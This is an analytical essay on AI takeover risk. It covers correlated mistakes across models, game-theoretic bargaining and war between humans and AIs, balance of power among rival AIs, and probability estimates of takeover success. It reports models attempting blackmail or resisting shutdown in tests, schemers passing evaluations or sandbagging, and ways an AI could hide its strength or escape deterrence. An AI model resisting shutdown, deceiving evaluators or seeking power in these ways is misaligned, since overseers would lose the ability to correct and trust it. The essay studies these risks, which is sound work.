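Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed more often than random guessing would predict, as did 97.5 percent of the pairs on Helm. This comparison exaggerates how alike the models are. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even unrelated models would make the same mistakes more often than chance predicts.

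Models from the same company had more errors in common, but accuracy mattered more. On Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. This rose to about 62 percent if they came from the same company, and to about 74 percent if they came from different companies but were both one standard deviation more accurate than average. Using AIs from several companies may therefore provide less protection as the AIs improve.

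Kim and colleagues then studied what happens when one model grades another's answers by comparing them with its own. Suppose both models are wrong on the same 20 questions. If they choose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, the grader marks 12 of those mistakes as correct. If both guessed randomly among three wrong answers, it would mark only about 7 as correct. The graders in the study overrated models less accurate than themselves, sometimes by a lot when both came from the same company. Someone who saw only the grades might wrongly conclude that the graders were favoring those models on purpose.

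Shared judgements can also make a large number of decision-makers much less useful. In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its AI ranked highest. If 20 firms chose independently, the chance that all of them would reject a given applicant would be 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3 percent. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent of applicants got no interviews. Some of these shared rejections may have been correct, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants may have been unsuitable for it. But the result shows how wrong a calculation that assumes independence can be, and the same assumption makes 20 AI critics look far safer than five.

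### Where shared mistakes come from

Developers train their models on much of the same public text, so a common misconception on the internet can end up in all of them. They also use similar methods to turn these models into helpful assistants, and these methods can reward the same bad habits. Finally, models can pick up one another's mistakes, because some developers train new models on the answers of older or stronger ones, and text from the internet now contains a great deal of AI writing.

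These causes are hard to tell apart from the outside. On Helm, Palmyra X V3, a model from the company Writer, and Google's text-unicorn gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, though there might be a private one.

Some of the agreement among the best models may come from wrong official answers to test questions, not from the models' training. Suppose a test has 100 questions, three of them with a wrong official answer, and every model gives the true answer to those three. On the other questions, each mistake is a random choice among three wrong answers. If two weak models are marked wrong on the same 30 questions, they agree on the three with wrong official answers and on about 9 of the other 27, which is 40 percent of the 30. If two strong models are marked wrong on the same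 6, they agree on those three and about one of the other three, or 67 percent. The strong models seem to share more errors, although their real mistakes are no more related than the weak models' are.

Even real shared mistakes on such tests are weak evidence of shared goals. The tests measure what a model knows or can work out, and two AIs with the same false beliefs could have completely different goals. Economists who learned from the same textbooks can make the same bad forecast while advising rival parties. Two AIs could also give quite different answers on a test and have the same hidden goal.

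Tests of misbehaviour are more relevant, and their results are mixed. In June 2025, Anthropic put models from several developers into invented situations in which they faced replacement. *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself* (Salib, 2025) reports that essentially every model was willing to attempt blackmail or corporate espionage, which looks like a failure shared across the industry. But *Shutdown Resistance in Reasoning Models* reports that when Palisade Research explicitly told models to allow a shutdown, three OpenAI models still resisted, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied in every test. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter et al., 2026) also found large differences between models. Some interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to.

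Models from different developers probably share some bad tendencies, though to very different degrees. Strong pressure can bring out these tendencies in every model at once. Under a clear instruction, only one developer's models might misbehave, and the others could then help contain them.

### From present models to capable schemers

People who use one AI to supervise another already have reason to worry about both problems, because today's models sometimes protect an AI they have only read about and overlook mistakes they would make themselves. A capable schemer would act differently, behaving well during a test to avoid being caught. Kimi K2.5 instead misbehaved, and in 99 percent of those cases its written reasoning acknowledged the conflict with its instructions and gave a justification.

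Shutting down a peer as instructed in such a test could even make a model slightly more likely to be a schemer, given what we know about it. Suppose 10 models in 100 are schemers, and they always recognise the test and shut their peer down as instructed. Of the other 90, suppose 60 percent also follow the instruction and the rest protect the peer out of misplaced loyalty. Then 64 models pass, including the 10 schemers, so a model that passes has about a 16 percent chance of being a schemer, up from 10 percent before the test. The effect disappears if schemers often fail to recognise the test, but Anthropic has found that its models can sometimes tell when someone is testing them.

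For the same reason, the replication's finding that larger Qwen3.5 models were generally less protective than small ones offers only limited reassurance. The larger models might understand their instructions better, or they might be better at noticing a test. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour either. The replication followed a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, through three stages of training and added up its rates for four kinds of misbehaviour. The total hardly changed (16.3, 17.5, then 15.1). But one kind became much rarer while another became more common, so a developer that tested only for the first kind would have thought the training was working.

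The experiments also don't test the bargain that a takeover by rival AIs would probably depend on, because no model in them stood to gain anything like a share of the world's resources. A model that protects other AIs from unfair dismissal might still report them immediately if it found them planning to seize power.

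## Whether bargains and balances that include humans would last

AIs that side with one another might still prefer a deal with humans to a war against them. Most conflicts between states end in a deal, and political scientists have fairly precise explanations for why others end in war. Those explanations also apply to a conflict between humans and AIs of comparable power, although AIs differ from states in ways that make some promises harder to believe.

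### Why a deal usually exists

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) starts from the fact that fighting is costly. Suppose two people can divide $100 between them, or each pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. The fight is worth $30 to each (half of $100, minus $20), so both do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

Now suppose a group of AIs would win a war against humans with probability 0.6, and the war would cost each side 0.1 of everything at stake. War is then worth 0.5 to the AIs and 0.3 to humans. Both sides do better with any split that gives the AIs between 0.5 and 0.7. In general, if p is the AIs' chance of winning, both sides prefer peace when:

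p − AIs' cost of war < AIs' share < p + humans' cost of war

Such a range exists whenever fighting causes losses, the sides can divide what they are fighting over, and neither likes to gamble. The last condition could fail for an AI. If it valued a share x at only x², half the world would be worth a quarter as much to it as the whole. It would then demand a share of at least 0.71 to give up a war it valued at 0.5, while humans would give it at most 0.7. Fearon thought few national leaders liked risk this much, with Hitler a possible exception. But developers can't yet guarantee an AI's goals, so they can't guarantee its attitude to risk.

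Humans also have less to bargain with as AIs get stronger. If AIs were certain to win a war and would lose only 1% of what was at stake by fighting, they would never accept a deal that left humans more than 1%. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* therefore covers only AIs with roughly human-level power. It compares conflict with far stronger AIs to people stepping on ant-hills.

### Disagreement about who would win

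A deal may be impossible if both sides are too confident. Suppose the AIs put their chance of victory at 0.8, while humans put it at 0.5. With the same costs as before, the AIs won't accept less than 0.7 of the total and humans won't accept less than 0.4, but those shares add up to 1.1.

Fearon argues that two rational sides with the same information should reach the same estimate, so if their estimates differ, at least one must know something the other doesn't. They could tell each other, but a weak side gains by claiming to be strong, so neither can rely on the other's claims. A side may also lose its advantage by proving that it has one. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought the odds were about even if his side attacked immediately. Japan had much better intelligence, but explaining its plans would have helped Russia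 defeat them. Similarly, an AI that had found a way to shut down a power grid couldn't demonstrate it without helping engineers block it.

Goldstein expects humans and AIs to disagree about their chances of winning a war more than two states would. Test scores don't convert into a probability of victory, many of the weapons would be new, and the two sides would have no earlier wars with each other to learn from. People who doubt that AIs can have goals of their own might also dismiss a real threat.

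Humans disagree about the odds of an AI takeover. Cotra thinks misaligned AIs could seize power once militaries depend on them. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) calls it unlikely that rogue AI would overthrow governments by military force. If an AI agreed with Cotra and a president agreed with Steckler, they might find no terms both would accept.

Goldstein recommends better tests of military ability, more research into how AIs reach their decisions, and war games that involve AI. These would help if an AI wanted people to know its strength. A scheming AI would rather seem weak until it was ready, so it might deliberately do badly on the tests. If people discovered its real strength, they would know what to offer it, but they might also realise that it would soon outgrow any deal.

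### A promise that a growing AI can't make

Even if both sides agree about the odds, they may fight because the odds are about to change. Suppose everyone expects the AIs' chance of winning to rise from 0.6 to 0.9, with the costs of war unchanged:

| | Now | After the AIs improve |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs' chance of winning** | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| **What war is worth to humans** | 0.3 | 0 |
| **Humans' share in a deal both sides prefer to war** | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.2 |

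The AIs could promise to leave humans with 0.4 permanently. But once they had improved, they could get more by threatening war, and no court could stop them. Humans can foresee this, so they expect at most 0.2 in the long run if they keep the peace, whereas fighting now is worth 0.3.

The AIs might try to compensate humans in advance, perhaps by giving them everything until the improvement comes. If w is how much weight humans give to the time after that, fighting now is still better when:

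(1 − w) × 1 + w × 0.2 < 0.3

This is true when w is above 0.875. If the AIs were going to improve in a year and humans cared equally about each of the next 50 years, w would be 0.98. So patient humans may strike first. They have a reason to do so whenever the AIs' chance of winning will rise by more than the war's combined cost to both sides, which is 0.2 here.

The humans in this example fear the peace they will have to accept later, not a later attack by the AIs. Fearon stresses that such a war can happen even when each side knows the other's motives, so an AI couldn't prevent it just by being open about its goals. The AIs would gain by waiting, so they would have a reason to hide how fast they were improving.

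The advantage of surprise can also make peace impossible. Suppose the AIs would win with probability 0.75 if they attacked first, but only 0.45 if humans did. The AIs would then need a share of at least 0.65 not to attack, and humans at least 0.45. These add up to more than 1, so no division could satisfy both. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, traces both kinds of war to a common mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power. Fearon doubted that surprise alone had caused many wars. Before 1914, European leaders had lived in peace for years with the same weapons that they later thought favoured the attacker. AI might be more dangerous in this respect, because new ways of attacking could appear before anyone had learned to live with the old ones.

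### Slowing the shift or sharing the gains

Goldstein recommends limiting how quickly AIs improve, and especially how much they can improve themselves. He cites later work by Fearon suggesting that rational sides may be able to avoid war when power shifts gradually, since the stronger side can make up for each small loss as it happens. But a gradual shift can still leave humans with almost nothing, and they might end up with a share between 0 and 0.2 even if they keep the peace at every step.

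A limit on self-improvement would be hard to negotiate, because it would affect each side's strength in later negotiations. An off switch raises the same problem, since an AI that accepts one loses much of its power to resist the next demand. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands from Finland, apparently because he thought he needed them to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a costly war that both had wanted to avoid.

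Fearon notes that a rising state can reassure its rivals by giving away some of its new strength. In classical European diplomacy, states that gained territory sometimes allowed others to make matching gains. AIs might find this easier than states did, because computers are easier to divide than provinces. In the example, the AIs might give humans enough computers to keep their own chance of winning from rising above 0.75. The rise would then be smaller than the combined cost of war, and humans would no longer have a clear reason to strike first. However, the computers would help only if humans had AI they could trust to run on them.

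Some proposed deals between states have the same weakness as the AIs' promise. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Aschenbrenner's suggestion that America should offer China a deal once it is clear that America will win the race to superintelligence. America would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the benefits, and China would accept limits on its own AI. But by then China could do little to hold America to its promise. An earlier deal would be easier to enforce, because both sides could still walk away from it.

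If war came anyway, both sides might still want to limit it. Goldstein gives payoffs of 0.4 each for a limited war and 0.1 each for a total one. If only one side holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do the same. States often become this confident without an agreement, because some limits are obvious, such as stopping at a coastline, sparing civilians or not using nuclear weapons.

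AIs may have no civilians or cities, and their data centres may be in human cities. Goldstein therefore suggests creating matching targets, for instance by publicly pairing each human city with a group of computers. He also considers giving AIs their own territory, such as Antarctica. This would give them something to lose, but power stations and factories there would make them less dependent on humans.

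### Rights that give AIs something to lose

Under today's laws, an AI can't own anything, and its developer may delete it at any time. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that this traps humans and AIs in a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does best by permanently disabling or destroying the other, whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. They propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue those who harm them, as companies can. Humans and AIs could then make many small trades that would be worth more to both than a war.

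In the earlier example, suppose peaceful trade is worth an extra 0.15 to each side. After the AIs improve, war is worth 0.8 to them, so they would accept a share of 0.65 plus their 0.15 from trade. Humans could then get up to 0.35, plus 0.15 from trade, for a total of 0.5, which is much better than the 0.3 they could expect from fighting now. But the AIs might drive a harder bargain, and the worst peaceful outcome for humans would be only 0.15.

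Repeated dealings usually help people cooperate because anyone who cheats can expect to be punished later. Fearon uses the example of two gunslingers to explain why this may fail. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. The victim couldn't punish the shooter, however often the two would otherwise have met. So if an AI could destroy humans in one attack, trade can protect them only if the AI would be worse off without what they sell.

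*AI Rights for Human Safety* argues that simply banning needless harm to AIs, as many laws do for animals, would have little effect. At first sight this conflicts with *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, in which the risk of shutdown is what drives an AI to rebel. That model has an AI that receives a reward r at every step and values each step 1 percent less than the one before. If it obeys, it faces a fixed chance of shutdown at each step. If it takes over, it pays a one-time cost C and is safe from then on:

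value of obeying = r ÷ (1 − 0.99 × (1 − chance of shutdown))

value of taking over = 99r − C

With a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step, obeying is worth about 50r, so the AI rebels unless its losses from a takeover would exceed about 49r. If the chance falls to 0.1 percent, obeying is worth about 91r, and losses of just over 8r are enough to deter the AI.

The model assumes that every takeover succeeds. If failure meant shutdown and the attempt had no other downside, rebellion would be worthwhile for the AI only with a 51 percent chance of success in the first case and a 92 percent chance in the second. So protection from shutdown could matter a great deal, if the AI believed it would be protected. Trade might convince it, because humans would lose money by deleting a useful partner.

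Protecting AIs from shutdown would also make it harder for people to stop one that turned out to be dangerous. Letting AIs own property could make the problem worse by giving a misaligned AI a legal way to buy computers and hire people while it waits. Property helps keep the peace only if having more to lose deters the AI more than a better chance of winning tempts it.

### How long AIs would need humans

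AIs might keep buying human labour even after they could do every job better. Suppose that in an hour a computer running an AI can complete 100 designs or 20 repairs, while a person can complete one design or two repairs. The AI would have to give up 10 designs to do two repairs itself, so it gains by buying them from the person for, say, four designs. Economists call this comparative advantage, and it means that humans would usually have something to sell.

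People might still not earn enough to live on. The person's two repairs save the AI a tenth of an hour of computing. If the land and energy that support a person for an hour could run the computer for more than a tenth of an hour, the AI would gain more by taking those resources than by trading. Property law might prevent this for as long as someone enforced it. As AIs got more efficient, the temptation to change the law would grow.

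AIs could also depend on humans for power stations, mines and chip factories. If industry run entirely by AIs and robots began at 1 percent of the size of human-run industry and doubled every year, it would catch up in a little over six and a half years. If it doubled every three months, it would catch up in about 20 months. Humans could see the factories going up and slow their construction, but companies and governments in a race would have reasons to build them.

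AIs' need for law might last longest. If AIs lived under the same laws as humans, as Hanson hoped, an AI that robbed humans would make every other AI's property less secure. This would protect humans more if there were many AIs with different goals than if there were a single AI, which would not need courts. But AIs could build their own courts or merge, as Dai expects. Humans would then depend on the AIs' goodwill, or on rivalry among them.

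### When states resist the strongest

Other powers might also enforce a deal that humans couldn't enforce alone. In *Theory of International Politics* (1979), Kenneth Waltz argued that states tend to join the weaker side, because the stronger side threatens them more. For the same reason, misaligned AIs might help humans against whichever AI was closest to winning.

Later scholars found that states often don't balance against the strongest power. Stephen Walt argued that states respond to threats and not just to power, so they also consider a rival's distance, weapons and apparent intentions. A weak state with no allies nearby may give in. Randall Schweller pointed out that some states join the stronger side for a share of the winnings, as Italy did in 1940. A project led by William Wohlforth examined more than 2,000 years of history and found that domination by one power was about as common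 as balance. In ancient China, for example, the state of Qin bribed and divided its rivals, then conquered them one after another.

States may also leave the work to others. Suppose any one of several rivals can stop the leader, at a cost equal to a fifth of what each of them gains if somebody does. They decide separately, and each is willing to act only if the others might not. If n is the number of rivals, the standard solution is:

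chance that nobody acts = 0.2^(n ÷ (n − 1))

The chance that no rival resists is 4 percent with two rivals, 13 percent with five and 17 percent with ten. Adding rivals can therefore make resistance less likely when any one of them could stop the leader alone. If stopping the leader takes several rivals, having more of them adds strength, but they also have to agree on who bears the burden.

Waltz thought that two great powers were safer than many for this reason, since each had to watch only one rival and couldn't expect anyone else to do it. Karl Deutsch and David Singer had argued the opposite in 1964, saying that with more powers, each would have less attention to spare for any one enemy and more interests in common with the rest. Both arguments are about war among great powers, but two AIs at peace with each other may be more dangerous to humans than two that aren't.

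A balance can also survive while its weaker members disappear. Prussia, Austria and Russia divided Poland among themselves in three stages between 1772 and 1795, and Poland ceased to exist for over a century. Each took land partly so that the others wouldn't gain too much. Matching gains in this way can reassure rivals, but here the gains came at Poland's expense. Humans would be in a similar position if AIs could divide human territory more easily than they could agree to protect it.

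War on the Rocks describes Schweller's more recent view that balancing will fade as power spreads, because governments will concentrate on problems at home. If he is right, having many powerful states doesn't ensure that any of them will defend another.

### Where AIs differ from states

Balancing takes time, and AIs may change too fast for it. European states fought seven coalition wars against revolutionary and Napoleonic France before they finally won in 1815. Suppose one AI project has a fifth of the world's power and everyone else has the rest. If its strength doubles every six months relative to theirs, it will match all of them combined after a year. *Will there be an AI hegemon?* warns that a leading company could pass this point before its opponents, who are stronger for now, have formed a coalition against it.

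The same essay cites the disputes between Anthropic and the US government as an example of a state resisting a company's growing power, and suggests that Anthropic's success in them may mean this resistance is weakening. That conclusion looks premature. In September 2026 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, though another court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional in August. *The AI Balance of Power*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the dispute shows there is no predictable balance of power between companies and the state. It also warns that governments may not see sudden advances coming, because the companies understand the technology better.

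Geography helps states balance one another's power, since armies get weaker as they move further from home and neighbours can see them coming. These limits don't apply to an AI that can run in any data centre. It might also attack an opponent from inside, through systems the opponent bought for its own defence.

An AI with a hidden copy has less reason to fear destruction, so threats against it are weaker. But it also has less reason to attack first, since it could survive a surprise attack. Waltz partly relied on the idea that competition weeds out states that behave badly, though few states have disappeared in recent decades. AI models disappear much more often, but so far this is because companies replace them with better products. The models that survive are the ones customers and developers prefer, and those may not be the ones that keep their promises.

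### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a way for states to keep any one of them from getting too far ahead. If a state makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals sabotage the project, starting with spying and covert cyberattacks and bombing data centres if necessary. No state makes such a bid because each knows its rivals will respond this way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. To keep it stable, they want states to agree in advance on how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

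In Fearon's terms, sabotage is a cheap form of preventive war. Israel did something similar in 1981, when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor instead of waiting to see whether Iraq would build a bomb. Suppose a leader's success would cost its rival 0.3, sabotage has an even chance of preventing it, and a war would cost the rival 0.5. If sabotage costs nothing else, it is worthwhile when:

0.5 × 0.3 > chance that sabotage leads to war × 0.5

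The rival should therefore act if it thinks the risk of war is below 30 percent. If the leader spreads its work over many hidden sites, so that sabotage succeeds only one time in ten, that threshold falls to 6 percent.

Secrecy is therefore a serious problem for the proposal, because rivals may not notice when ordinary research becomes a bid for dominance. Sabotage may also delay a project without ending it. If each attack delayed the leader by six months and carried a 5 percent risk of war, preventing anyone from winning for five years would take ten attacks, with about a 40 percent chance of at least one war. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat alone would usually be enough, but a threat works only if the leader expects its rivals to notice in time.

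Rivals may also be unwilling to act. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* includes a scenario in which they accept token concessions from the leader and never sabotage it. If several states could act, each might hope that another would take the risk.

Others fear that states would go to war before anyone builds superintelligence. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's theory of war to states racing to superintelligence and finds a significant risk of this, mainly because the likely winner can't credibly promise restraint. NonZero Newsletter puts America's lead over China at about seven months and adds that China would have more reason to strike first if that lead lasted or grew as AI came close to letting one country dominate the others. On this view, export controls that widen the lead make the world less stable.

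Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* argues that the comparison with nuclear weapons fails because the first side to build human-level AI would gain a huge advantage. Nuclear rivals can wait because each can still retaliate, but AI rivals might rush to launch an unsafe system to stop the other side from launching first. This is a strong objection if the first AI would be decisive. If the side that was behind could still defend itself, as it probably could against a slow attack, it would have less reason to launch an unsafe system or sabotage the leader.

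MAIM would keep AI power more evenly divided among states, but it wouldn't align anyone's AI. It could prevent a takeover by stopping a dangerous project early or by giving safety researchers more time. It would offer much less protection against AIs that several states already use.

### Whether anyone can deter an AI

Gunitsky (2026), in *We're all going to die?*, doubts that nuclear theory can explain relations between humans and AIs. A state that starts a nuclear war risks its own cities and people, but a misaligned AI has no territory, population or industry to lose. People can threaten to turn it off, but the threat deters it only if it expects to be punished and cares about its own survival. Some of the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in July apparently didn't expect to be punished. Gunitsky also wonders whether an AI would fear shutdown when someone could instantly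 copy it to another server.

However, some models do resist shutdown, so the threat of it might deter them, and an AI with long-term goals would want at least one copy of itself to keep running. The property rights that Salib and Goldstein propose would also give AIs some assets to lose if they broke a bargain. Even then, the shutdown threat would have to cover every copy that shared the AI's goal, and the AI would have to believe that humans could find them all.

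Gunitsky thinks relations between governments and their armies are a better comparison. An army strong enough to defend a country is also strong enough to overthrow its government. Officers obey partly because they expect their superiors to notice and punish disobedience. Dictators who fear a coup promote loyal officers over competent ones, split up the chain of command and stop units from sharing information. These measures make the army worse at fighting other countries, much as safety measures can make an AI less useful.

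Dictators accept this loss because they fear their own officers. A government that trusted its AI and feared China would probably choose differently, so the comparison supports Kokotajlo's doubt that countries in a race would divide their forces among several companies' AIs. Competition between states can keep any one of them from dominating the world, but it can also make each less careful about the AI in its own army.

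An army of machines could also change sides faster than an army of people. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, points out that soldiers and officers can refuse a plainly illegal order, so nobody can normally turn a whole army against its country with one command. If AI replaced them, a single hacker, plotter or misaligned system might gain control of a decisive share of the force. Two evenly matched countries could then fall under the same AI's control within a day.

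Torges recommends safeguards adapted from nuclear weapons. Machines would check that orders were genuine, no single system would have access to too much of the force, and major attacks would need the approval of more than one person. Commanders have good reasons to want the first two, which protect their own control, but they are more likely to resist the third because it would limit what they could order.

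## How the number of actors changes an estimate of takeover risk

Two people can accept the same arguments about rivals, alliances and bargains and still give very different odds of a takeover, because they weigh those arguments differently. Writing the estimate as a sum makes it easier to find where they part. An AI that attempts a takeover is in one of three situations. It may be stronger than everyone else combined, it may belong to an alliance of AIs of similar strength, or it may have rivals of similar strength that don't join it. The chance that the attempt succeeds is then:

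chance of success = d × S₁ + (1 − d) × c × S₂ + (1 − d) × (1 − c) × S₃

Here d is the chance that one system is dominant, and c is the chance that the AIs ally if none is dominant. S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the chances of success when one system is dominant, when many systems ally, and when many systems don't ally.

Ruth and Omar are invented, and their figures are illustrative. Ruth expects rival AIs to side with one another, while Omar expects a balance of power.

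| | Ruth | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| **One system is dominant (d)** | 40% | 20% |
| **If there are many, they ally (c)** | 80% | 10% |
| **Success with one dominant system (S₁)** | 90% | 80% |
| **Success with many that ally (S₂)** | 80% | 50% |
| **Success with many that don't ally (S₃)** | 10% | 5% |
| **Overall chance of success** | 76% | 24% |

They disagree about every input, but not all of the disagreements matter equally. Suppose each of them adopts the other's view on one point and keeps the rest:

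| What they adopt from the other | Ruth's 76% becomes | Omar's 24% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of one dominant system** | 71% | 38% |
| **Chance that many AIs ally** | 46% | 49% |
| **All three chances of success** | 57% | 32% |

Omar's and Ruth's estimates both depend most on the chance of an alliance, which also determines how much they should care about keeping AI power spread out. If a policy made a dominant system 10 percentage points less likely, Omar's estimate would fall by about 7 points but Ruth's by only about 2, because she expects the extra AIs to join the attack.

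Other people's estimates would depend mainly on a different question. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's imagined forecaster thought a single winner at least 92 percent likely, and someone with that view could change their mind completely about alliances without moving their total by more than 8 percentage points. Steckler thinks seizing hard power is much harder than many people suppose, so he would presumably give a takeover a low chance of success in all three situations, and the number of AIs would hardly affect his estimate.

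### Misalignment with a common cause

The chance of an alliance depends partly on whether any of the other AIs side with humans. Cotra expects the AIs that run rival militaries to have had broadly similar training, which could easily give all of them incentives to undermine human control. If so, whether one of them is aligned is correlated with whether the others are.

Let m be the chance that any one system is misaligned, and r the chance that a common cause settles the matter for all of them at once. With n systems:

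chance that all are misaligned = r × m + (1 − r) × mⁿ

If m is 50 percent, the results are:

| Chance of a common cause (r) | 1 system | 2 systems | 5 systems | 20 systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 25% | 3% | almost 0 |
| **0.1** | 50% | 28% | 8% | 5% |
| **0.6** | 50% | 40% | 31% | 30% |

If the systems' alignment has no common cause, each new system makes it much more likely that humans have at least one ally. If there is a common cause, the chance that every system is misaligned never falls below r × m, however many systems there are, where m is each system's chance of being misaligned and r is the strength of the common cause. At r = 0.6, nearly all the benefit comes from the first few systems. This greatly reduces the protection humans would get from a large population of AIs like the one Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein describe. If 50 AIs each have a 90 percent chance of being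 misaligned, the chance that all of them are misaligned is about 0.5 percent when they are independent and about 45 percent when r is 0.5.

Nobody knows the right value of r. Experiments have found that models share many mistakes, but those are mostly mistakes of knowledge, and r is about goals. The formula also oversimplifies, since a common cause might affect only three of five developers.

A common cause can also make every system *aligned*, a benefit people tend to overlook. With five systems and m at 50 percent, increasing r from 0 to 0.6 raises both the chance that all five are aligned and the chance that all five are misaligned from 3 to 31 percent. The chance that at least one is misaligned falls from 97 to 69 percent.

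Whether shared misalignment makes a takeover more or less likely depends on how well aligned AIs can defend people. Suppose there is an attempt whenever any of the five AIs is misaligned, and it has a 70 percent chance of success if all of them are. If having at least one aligned AI cuts that chance to 10 percent, the total risk rises from 12 percent at r = 0 to 26 percent at r = 0.6. If it cuts the chance only to 50 percent, the total risk falls from 49 percent to 41 percent over the same range of r. With m at 50 percent, shared misalignment increases the danger only if having some aligned AIs would cut an attacker's chances by more than half. So people like Omar, who count on friendly AIs to resist, have the most reason to worry about AIs being trained in similar ways.

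### More systems, more attempts

The three-case sum assumes an attempt has been made, and there will probably be more attempts in a world with more AIs. If each system has a 10 percent chance of attempting a takeover, independently of the others, the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, where n is the number of systems. That is 19 percent with two systems, 41 percent with five and 88 percent with twenty.

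Five systems are therefore safer than one only if rivalry makes success much less likely. The chance of an attempt is about four times as high, so the chance of success must fall to about a quarter of its original level (10 ÷ 41) to keep the total risk the same. If a lone system would succeed 60 percent of the time, an attempt with five systems must succeed less than about 15 percent of the time. This calculation treats simultaneous attempts as one. If each attempt has a separate chance of success, that chance must fall to about a fifth of its original level.

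Suppose each of five systems has a 10 percent chance of attempting a takeover. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 41 percent. If there is a 60 percent chance that a common cause makes all five act alike, and they otherwise decide independently, the chance of at least one attempt is 22 percent. For five systems to pose no more risk than one, an attempt's chance of success then has to fall only to a little under half of what it would be with one system. However, in more than a quarter of the cases with an attempt, all five would try at once, which is when rivalry between them is least likely to help.

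Attempts spread over time are different because people can learn from the failures. Suppose there are five attempts in sequence, each with a 10 percent chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 41 percent if nobody learns anything, but 18 percent if people halve the chance of success after every failure. Carlsmith thinks frightening incidents could lead to recalls, new laws and even worldwide bans on some systems, but he warns against relying on such incidents. Penalties for lying may teach a system only to avoid lies that people would detect, and more capable systems are better at predicting which attempts would fail. Incidents could therefore become rarer even if alignment had not improved.

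Some AIs might attempt a takeover even when they are unlikely to succeed. Taylor (2026), in *Misguided power-seeking*, describes models that learn during training to seek power for its own sake. Such a model could be excellent at hacking but unable to judge whether a particular hack would help it take over, so it might carry out dangerous steps of a plan that had no plausible chance of working. Taylor expects this danger to arrive before the danger from AIs that choose their moment well.

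A simple count of incidents is a poor guide to the total risk. If there is one serious attempt with a 40 percent chance of success and nine hopeless ones, the average chance of success is 4 percent, but the chance of a takeover is still 40 percent.

### What Carlsmith's 40 percent covers

The best-known published figure for this stage of the argument comes from Carlsmith. In 2021 he gave these probabilities for his six conditions by 2070, each assuming the ones before it:

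| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| **Powerful AI that plans and understands power is feasible** | 65% |
| **There are strong incentives to build it** | 80% |
| **Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to deploy** | 40% |
| **Some deployed systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage** | 65% |
| **Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity** | 40% |
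| **This is an existential catastrophe** | 95% |

Carlsmith's original probabilities multiply to about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. His 65 percent for feasibility also looks low given recent progress. Raising it to 100 percent and leaving the other probabilities unchanged would increase the original estimate from about 5 percent to 8 percent.

The 40 percent for disempowerment covers everything that all misaligned systems do up to 2070, and it applies only in a world where they have already done enormous damage, so it is not quite the chance that an attempted takeover succeeds. Carlsmith pointed out that a trillion dollars of damage is roughly six Hurricane Katrinas, which is far short of humans losing control. But he thought a world that had let that much damage happen would be in serious trouble.

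Carlsmith's 40 percent is also an average over worlds with one powerful AI and worlds with many. He listed ways an AI might gain power, including hacking, money, computing power and human helpers, and thought they mattered in roughly similar ways in both. Replacing the 40 percent with Omar's 24 percent would make Carlsmith's overall estimate 3 percent, and replacing it with Ruth's 76 percent would make it 10 percent. These results are rough, since Omar's and Ruth's figures are for a single attempt. They also leave out any effect the number of developers has on the earlier steps of the estimate, where more developers could mean more careless ones.

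### How his reviewers differed

Twelve people reviewed the report, and eleven gave their own figure for disempowerment:

| Reviewer | Disempowerment, given the earlier conditions | Catastrophe by 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| **Daniel Kokotajlo** | 95% | 65% |
| **Anonymous software engineer** | 90% | 2% |
| **Eli Lifland** | 80% | 30% |
| **David Wallace** | 75% | 2% |
| **Neel Nanda** | 64% | 9% |
| **Ben Levinstein** | 50% | 12% |
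| **Christian Tarsney** | 50% | 3.5% |
| **Ben Garfinkel** | 30% | 0.4% |
| **Leopold Aschenbrenner** | 20% | 0.5% |
| **David Thorstad** | 0.5% | 0.00002% |
| **Anonymous computer scientist** | far below 1% | below 0.001% |

The median estimate for disempowerment is 50 percent, a little above Carlsmith's own figure. The twelfth reviewer, Nate Soares, combined several steps and put the overall risk above 77 percent.

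People who gave a high probability of disempowerment often gave a low probability of catastrophe. Wallace thought misaligned AIs that had already done a trillion dollars of damage would probably win, but gave only a 10 percent chance that anyone could build such systems by 2070. The software engineer considered the trillion dollars of damage unlikely. So even if they all knew how many AIs make a takeover fail, most of these people's estimates would still differ widely.

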